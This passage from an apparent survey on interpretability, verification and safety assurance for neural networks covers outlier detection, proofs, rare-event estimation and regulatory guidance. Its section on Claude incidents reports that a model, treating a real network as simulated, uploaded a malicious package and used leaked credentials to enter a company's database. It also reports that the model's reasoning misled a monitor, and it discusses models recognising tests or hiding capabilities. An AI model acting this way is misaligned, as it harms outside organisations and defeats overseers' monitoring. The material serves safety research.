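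Unlike the individual cases, *Domino* reports a success rate. It tests its method in 1,235 settings with known problem groups, including rare subgroups, spurious correlations and wrong labels. The method accurately identified only 36% of the groups, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the exact name of the group in 35% of settings.

Even when a method correctly finds a group of inputs on which a model fails, a person can draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups from two such methods and asked them where an object-recognition model was likely to fail. The methods helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but participants had difficulty forming correct hypotheses.

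A description can fit a group of pictures without identifying the cause of the model's errors on them. Suppose a model gets 16 of the 20 pictures in a group wrong, and nearly all 20 show skiers in snow. If the model gets 360 of the 400 pictures of skiers in the validation set right, its error rate on skiers is 10%. If its error rate on all other pictures is also 10%, a developer would be wrong to conclude that it fails on skiers. The developer can test this conclusion by collecting new pictures that match the description and measuring the error rate on them.

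All these methods need labelled errors. They can use known failures to make predictions about similar inputs, which makes them useful after an unfamiliar kind of input has begun to arrive. Outlier detectors flag unusual inputs without labels, but do not identify which of those inputs the model gets wrong.

### Looking for unusual features

Bykov and colleagues look for outliers among a network's features instead of its inputs. They reason that a neuron detecting watermarks should behave differently from neurons detecting animals or vehicles, so it may stand out even if nobody thought to look for watermarks.

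To compare neurons, the method collects the inputs that activate each one most strongly. With real data, it divides a dataset into blocks and keeps the input from each block that activates the neuron most. For example, 50,000 pictures in 100 blocks of 500 would give 100 pictures per neuron, so the comparison would depend less on a few extreme pictures than if it used only the top one. The method treats two neurons as close if each responds strongly to the other's pictures, and it counts a neuron far from all the others as an outlier.

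*DORA* replaces real pictures with synthetic ones from feature visualisation, so it needs no dataset. This addresses the main weakness of SpRAy and error grouping, which can miss a feature in the network if the developer has no picture that activates it. Bykov and colleagues report that its distances between neurons generally agreed with human judgements of similarity and helped detect unusual concepts they had inserted. In popular image models, outlying neurons often corresponded to undesired, spurious concepts.

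*DORA* can give an auditor a short list of neurons to investigate, but the auditor still has to test them on real inputs to find out what they do. An unusual feature may have little effect on the output. *DORA* may also miss a harmful cue that isn't unusual. For example, a network that recognises birds by the sky behind them may use an ordinary sky neuron with many close neighbours. Geirhos and colleagues also found that synthetic pictures may activate the network differently from photographs, and that a dishonest developer can manipulate them.

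### Claude models in real systems

Investigators of a language model incident usually start with a transcript of what the model wrote and did. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

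In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Unlike these tests, many of Claude's training environments really were simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards concluding that they were in a simulation whenever they were uncertain.

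Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless.

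Much of the evidence for this change came from experiments on the transcript. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. The investigators also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. Adding signs of a real network just before the model committed to the upload raised the share of continuations that acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change the model's actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

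The investigators examined internal activations with two tools. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation vector in words. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. The table gives the main results for Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model from another incident.

| Model and tool | Signal | How often | Comparison |
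|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, T-lens | Words of doubt where the text called the environment simulated | 11.6% of positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5, NLA | "This is real" where the text called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Mythos 5, NLA | Rationalising in answers to later questions | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
| Research model, NLA | Rationalising in answers to later questions | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

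Anthropic calls the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. The T-lens difference is small, and doubt was also common in the matched text. The 19% figure is more striking, but NLA descriptions can contain made-up details, and without a comparison nobody can tell how often "real" would appear in them by mistake. The rationalising signal could also be innocent, because a model writing an argument for continuing may produce activations that an NLA accurately describes as "building a justification".

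The comparison for the research model is weak too. In 225 of 300 answers to one question, it said it would not proceed against a real target, but it continued anyway in 210 of these and stopped in only 15. If the comparison used only those 15 and rationalising were just as common there, the chance of seeing no signal would still be about 48%.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises a broader objection to this tool. A description counts as successful if a second model can rebuild the activations from it, but that success, like Hans's correct answers, does not show how the system reached the result.

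The activation analysis agreed with the other tests and did not depend on the model's own account. But the edited transcripts did not depend on that account either, and they measured what changed the model's actions. Anthropic places most trust in the written reasoning and the answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as a person. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

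Anthropic had no warning from any of this beforehand. Its tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to a real network.

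## From explaining behaviour to guaranteeing safety

Investigators explained the Claude incidents, and most of the other failures in real systems, after they had happened. An airline or a hospital needs assurance beforehand, including for inputs that nobody has seen. Let bad(x) mean that the network's output on the input x would cause harm. A safety guarantee then takes one of two forms:

for every x in a stated set S, bad(x) is false

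or

for x drawn from a stated distribution D, the probability of bad(x) is at most ε

An attribution map describes a model's behaviour on a single input. A TCAV score or a circuit covers more inputs, but analysts usually compute it as an average over a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Neither provides a guarantee about the model's behaviour. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the impossibility theorems show that practitioners cannot infer how a model behaves even on neighbouring inputs from an attribution map without further knowledge of the model.

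Some explanations are detailed enough to run as models themselves, like the simplified bracket matchers that Friedman and colleagues built. These can transfer a guarantee to the network, but only down to their own rate of error. If the explanation's output is harmful with probability q, and its output differs from the network's with probability δ, then

probability of harm from the network ≤ q + δ

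Suppose a circuit gives the same answers as the full network on 99% of inputs and never gives a harmful answer. The network could still cause harm on up to 1% of inputs, which is far too often for an aircraft. To lower that limit to one in a million, the analyst would have to show that the circuit and the network disagree on no more than one input in a million. Showing this by sampling takes as many trials as testing the network directly.

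### Three million tests without a failure

Testing the network directly gives a bound that is easy to derive. If the network fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so reaching one in a million would then take about 4.7 million trials. Even that may not be enough, since a service that handles 100 million requests a day could stay within the bound and fail 100 times a day.

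The trials have to be independent, and three million video frames from 1,000 drives are not, because neighbouring frames show the same road in the same weather. If each drive counts as one trial, the test only shows that fewer than about 0.3% of drives contain a failure. A developer who repairs a fault has to start again with fresh inputs, because the old ones are no longer a fair test of the repaired network.

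The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the trials. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as it was in the test, the bound becomes

probability of failure in use ≤ r × 3/n

Suppose 1% of the test images show fog, but 20% of the images in use do. Foggy images are then 20 times as likely as in the test, and if nothing else about the images changes, the bound rises from 3/n to 60/n. An input that could never have appeared in the test has no finite r, so the test implies nothing about it. Semantic outliers, such as a fox shown to a cat-dog classifier, are usually of this kind, so a large test can support a strong claim about ordinary use without supporting any claim about them.

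### Proofs around a single image

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs without sampling any of them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use proofs to construct explanations. Their system, VeriX+, divides the pixels of an image into two sets, A and B, such that

if the pixels in A keep their values and each pixel in B changes by at most ε, the predicted label stays the same

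Set A is the explanation. It is minimal, meaning that if any pixel in A could also vary, some permitted change would alter the label.

Suppose the predicted class leads its nearest rival by 0.30. Changing pixels 1, 2 and 3 by ε can reduce this lead by up to 0.28, 0.15 and 0.10, and the reductions add up. Pixels 2 and 3 can vary together, because they reduce the lead by at most 0.25. If pixel 1 varied too, the total could reach 0.53, so pixel 1 must stay fixed, and it alone is the explanation. A program that lets pixel 1 vary first must keep the other two fixed, so it returns pixels 2 and 3. Both explanations are minimal, but the second is twice as large.

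VeriX+ therefore begins with the pixels that seem to matter least, based on a quick calculation of how far each could lower the predicted class's score. The effects of changing several pixels do not simply add up, so VeriX+ passes each candidate set to a solver, which searches for a permitted change that would let another class overtake the predicted one. If the solver proves there is none, the candidate pixels join set B. If it finds one or runs out of time, VeriX+ tries smaller groups and finally single pixels, and any pixel that still fails the check stays in A. Solver timeouts can therefore make the explanation larger than necessary, but not false.

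The search became much faster when pixels were tested in batches and the strongest rival class was checked first. The table compares VeriX+ with the earlier VeriX system on convolutional networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Images | Limit ε | Pixels in the explanation | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 5% | 105.7 → 100.8 | 439 → 42 |
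| GTSRB (1,024 pixels) | 1% | 569.0 → 355.8 | 1,898 → 251 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 1% | 664.8 → 553.5 | 1,617 → 371 |

On CIFAR-10, the average explanation fixes 54% of the image and lets the rest vary by only 1%. The images covered by the proof would all look nearly the same to a person, even though there are infinitely many of them. The guarantee doesn't cover an image of the same object from another angle, or any outlier that isn't almost identical to the explained image.

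The networks were also very small. The simplest digit network has two hidden layers of ten units each, which works out to 8,070 parameters, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million. Exact proofs get harder as networks grow because each ReLU unit can be on or off. Twenty units can have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of states, and 1,000 units can have more than 10³⁰⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but not reliably enough to make large networks easy to verify.

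VeriX+ explains wrong predictions as rigorously as correct ones, so its proof doesn't establish that the label is right. Explanations of wrong predictions do tend to be larger. For the simplest digit network, they averaged 399 pixels, compared with 177 for correct predictions. After adversarial training, these averages fell to 311 and 128, and the share of correctly labelled digits on which every pixel could vary within the limit rose from 4% to 52.3%. A developer can therefore train a network so that guarantees about it are easier to give, though here accuracy on ordinary digits fell slightly, from 93.8% to 92.9%.

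### Explanation size as an outlier score

Because uncertain predictions tend to have large explanations, Wu and colleagues tried using explanation size to detect outliers. They tested a digit classifier on 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, with the colour pictures converted to greyscale and cropped to the size of the digits. Explanation size separated the digits from the photographs with an AUROC of 93% and from the traffic signs with 98%, better than softmax confidence in both cases.

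These outliers look nothing like digits, so the test resembles the easier benchmarks on which SAID did well. An average of 42 seconds per digit is also too slow for most runtime monitors.

Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks implies a further weakness in the score. A pixel has to stay fixed when permitted changes could overcome the predicted class's lead. Far from the training data, that lead can grow without limit, while a change of at most ε can reduce it only by a limited amount. Eventually no pixel has to stay fixed, so the explanation is empty and the most extreme outliers would get the same score as a perfectly secure prediction. The argument does not apply directly to images, but it shows that a small explanation can accompany a confident mistake.

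Explanation size was about as good as confidence at detecting wrong predictions on ordinary images. Classifiers that used both measures distinguished wrong predictions from correct ones with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs, in tests where half the predictions were wrong.

### Proofs built from a mechanism

A proof about a whole task would be more useful than one about the surroundings of a single image. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an account of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. It does this for 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a short sequence.

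For such a task, brute force already gives a proof. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, and a computer can run the network on each. This quickly becomes impossible as sequences grow, since there are about 280 trillion sequences of eight numbers.

Knowing the mechanism can shorten the proof. Suppose an analyst finds that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can then bound how much attention a smaller number could get when a larger one is present. There are only 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers to check, and the results apply to every sequence that contains those pairs.

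The team compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds. Any error or omission in the account lowers the accuracy that can be proved, so the guarantee depends directly on the explanation.

The main obstacle was that small errors with no clear structure accumulate. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.01. If the directions are random, the effects together usually shift the score by about 0.1. Without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for a shift of 1, which may be enough to reverse the answer. Large networks have far more such effects, so a valid proof could guarantee almost nothing.

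Even a tight bound applies only to average accuracy on a completely specified set of inputs. If the proved accuracy is 98%, the remaining 2% could include every sequence that matters to a particular user. A proof about sequences of four numbers also doesn't cover sequences of five. Nobody can write down such a set for an image classifier, because it would have to define every picture of a dog.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

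Where a proof is out of reach, an estimate might still be useful. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, try to estimate failure probabilities that are too small for ordinary sampling to measure. For a model M, an input distribution D and an output property C, such as "contains working instructions for a weapon", the quantity is

probability that M(x) has property C, for x drawn from D

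An event much rarer than 1/n will almost certainly not appear among n random inputs. The observed rate is then zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

They tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The property was that the model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. For each of eight input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code, they ran the models about 4.3 billion times to establish the true probabilities. They chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of the targets even once.

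Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change:

estimate = average of [p(x)/q(x) if x produces the output, and 0 otherwise], for x drawn from q

Here p(x) is the probability of the input under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one. Suppose a single prompt triggers the output and makes up one in a million inputs. If q makes it half of all inputs, each sample of that prompt counts as p(x)/q(x) = 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Half the samples are that prompt, so the average is 10⁻⁶, the correct probability. One version of the method changes the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

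The other two methods don't need to find a trigger. The better one splits each activation vector just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. Suppose the target requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each of which occurs once in 1,000 inputs. The real sample contains about 66 of each but probably no input with both, while about one in a million artificial vectors has both.

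Importance sampling did best. Its first version was better on the smaller models and its random-walk version on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Recombining activations came next. The fourth method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same answer for every target.

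Wu and Hilton measure error with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The larger penalty for low estimates suits safety work, where underestimating a risk is usually the worse error. But the loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned, so the team adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. A practitioner who wants the probability of an event too rare to observe will usually have no true probabilities for fitting such a curve.

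*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines the weaknesses of both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no trigger, so its estimate is zero. Recombining activations tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they need not be. For example, if a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = a², the two are uncorrelated. Treating them as independent gives a = 0 and b = 1 a joint probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, but these values can never occur together.

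The paper's new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, using a score that measures how close the model is to the event. A probability of one in a million could be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step. The method needs inputs that come partway to triggering the event, and there may be none for a trojan that reacts only to a complete password.

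None of these estimates is a bound. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that they tested only inputs whose tokens are independent, unlike those in real sentences, and only single-token outputs. A developer could filter out a particular token they feared, but the dangerous behaviours involve long texts or plans.

To deal with outliers, they suggest making D wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive. But the probabilities then become extremely small. The models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if D makes all 20-token prompts equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. A prompt that makes up one in a million real inputs would be roughly 10⁸⁸ times as likely in use as under D. To rule out failures on such prompts, the developer would have to distinguish failure probabilities far below anything sampling could check.

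At that scale, estimating the probability of triggers may be feasible even if searching for them is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. In such a case, understanding how the model computes its output can support an estimate that searching for examples could not.

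Although importance sampling performed best in the comparison, the researchers remain interested in methods that use activations, because training a model to lower these methods' estimate of a dangerous output's probability might be a new way to make that output rarer. Doing the same with importance sampling is essentially adversarial training, in which the model learns from harmful inputs found by a search.

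### What reviews and assurance guidance require

A monitor that reliably caught every outlier could remove the need for a guarantee about how the network behaves on them. However, Salehi and colleagues explain in their survey of outlier detection that nobody can model all possible unknown distributions. They list explainability and robustness to deliberate attacks among the needs of future detectors. A detector is usually a network too, so an operator who relies on it has to ask the same questions about how it behaves on untried inputs.

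The survey also describes how the assumptions behind common detectors fail. One kind relies on an autoencoder trained on normal data to rebuild normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly. That doesn't always happen, and shifting a perfectly rebuilt picture by one pixel can produce a large error. Another kind estimates the probability density of the data and flags low-density inputs, but some of these models give abnormal inputs a higher density than normal ones.

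A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how the second failure can happen. The log density at a point x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. Typical samples have ‖x‖² close to 1,000, so their log density is about 500 below the maximum. The maximum is at the origin, although practically no sample comes near it. A detector that flags low-density inputs would accept the origin as the most normal input possible.

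Under assurance guidance, developers should provide explanations in addition to evidence of performance. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) has separate objectives for explainability and learning assurance. Explanations help engineers and accident investigators understand a system, and help crews use its output. The case that the system works within its stated operating conditions rests mainly on requirements, control of the data, and testing.

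Medical regulators make a similar distinction. In *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), agencies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom ask developers to test devices under clinically relevant conditions and to give users clear information. An explanation can help inform users, but a plausible heat map does not meet the testing requirement.

For road vehicles, the standard ISO 21448 (2022) sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Explanation methods can help by revealing unknown hazards. For example, SpRAy revealed that a network had learned to associate blue padding with airplanes. But these methods can't show how many unknown hazards remain.

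### A safety argument for a language model

No one can currently prove that a large language model is safe, so developers combine weaker kinds of evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. A model is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic supports its claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes deliberately designed to cause problems, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of the models themselves.

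Anthropic separately claims that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations, is low. This kind of misalignment is the closest parallel to a fault that only an outlier would trigger. Anthropic lists as limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, there is a distribution shift between testing and use, however closely the test prompts resemble real ones.

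*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Such a review can find gaps in the argument, but not misalignment that Anthropic's own tests missed.

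Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review. They had less access to information than Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews.

The possibility that models can detect tests is especially serious because it can affect several pieces of evidence at once. Suppose the chance of a hidden fault starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Three independent tests find nothing, and each clean result is half as likely with a fault as without one. The odds fall to 1 to 72, a chance of about 1.4%. But if the fault stays hidden whenever the model detects a test, all three tests may miss it for the same reason. In the worst case they count as one test, and the odds fall only to 1 to 18, a chance of about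 5.3%.

Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. An argument from limited capability depends less on detecting misalignment, since it can hold even if the model's aims are bad. But it weakens as models become more capable, while misalignment remains hard to detect. It also needs its own tests to show that the model isn't hiding what it can do, and Anthropic lists hidden capabilities among its report's limitations.

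### The case for partial understanding

Partial understanding can make a safety argument stronger by reducing the number of tests it needs. Consider the network that locates runways for a landing system. Suppose an analysis showed that it can fail only when something hides part of the runway, which happens in 1 of 1,000 landings. The developer could then test only landings of that kind. If 3,000 independent tests produced no failure, the failure rate among them would be below about 1 in 1,000, and the overall rate would be below

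1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million

Without the analysis, the same bound would take three million tests. To achieve this reduction, the explanation only has to identify correctly where failures can occur, not describe the whole network.

Everything then depends on the word "only". If the network also fails on other landings, and those failures make up a share η of all landings, the bound becomes

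overall failure rate ≤ s × 3/n + η

where s is the share of landings in the suspected group and n the number of tests within it. To keep the total near one in a million, the developer has to show that η is smaller still. By testing, this takes millions of ordinary landings, which is what the analysis was supposed to avoid. A proof could do it, but the proofs available so far cover tiny networks or tiny changes to an image. The explanation itself may also fail under shift, as the simplified bracket matchers did on new structures.

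A good track record can't easily fill this gap. Suppose an explanation has correctly predicted the network's behaviour under 20 shifts, randomly sampled from those the network will encounter. The 95% upper confidence bound on the explanation's failure rate is still about 14%. In practice, the tested shifts aren't a random sample, because researchers choose those they can think of and have data for.

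Defenders of partial understanding can answer that this standard is unfair for outliers. Ordinary testing gives no bound for kinds of input that were not tested, so an explanation that has stayed accurate under some shifts may be the best evidence available. For example, Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation predicted which of a language model's answers were correct better than the model's confidence did in most of the shifted settings they tried. If two networks have the same test record, it is reasonable to choose the one whose identified mechanism has correctly predicted its behaviour under shift.

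That argument justifies preferring one network to another, but it does not provide the failure rate that a regulator needs to approve either. The benefit of a monitor is easier to measure. At its average FPR95, SAID would cut the number of outliers that pass unflagged nearly fourfold, provided that the outliers encountered in use resemble those in the benchmark and that someone handles every flagged input safely. Most outliers as difficult as those in SSB-Hard would still pass unflagged.
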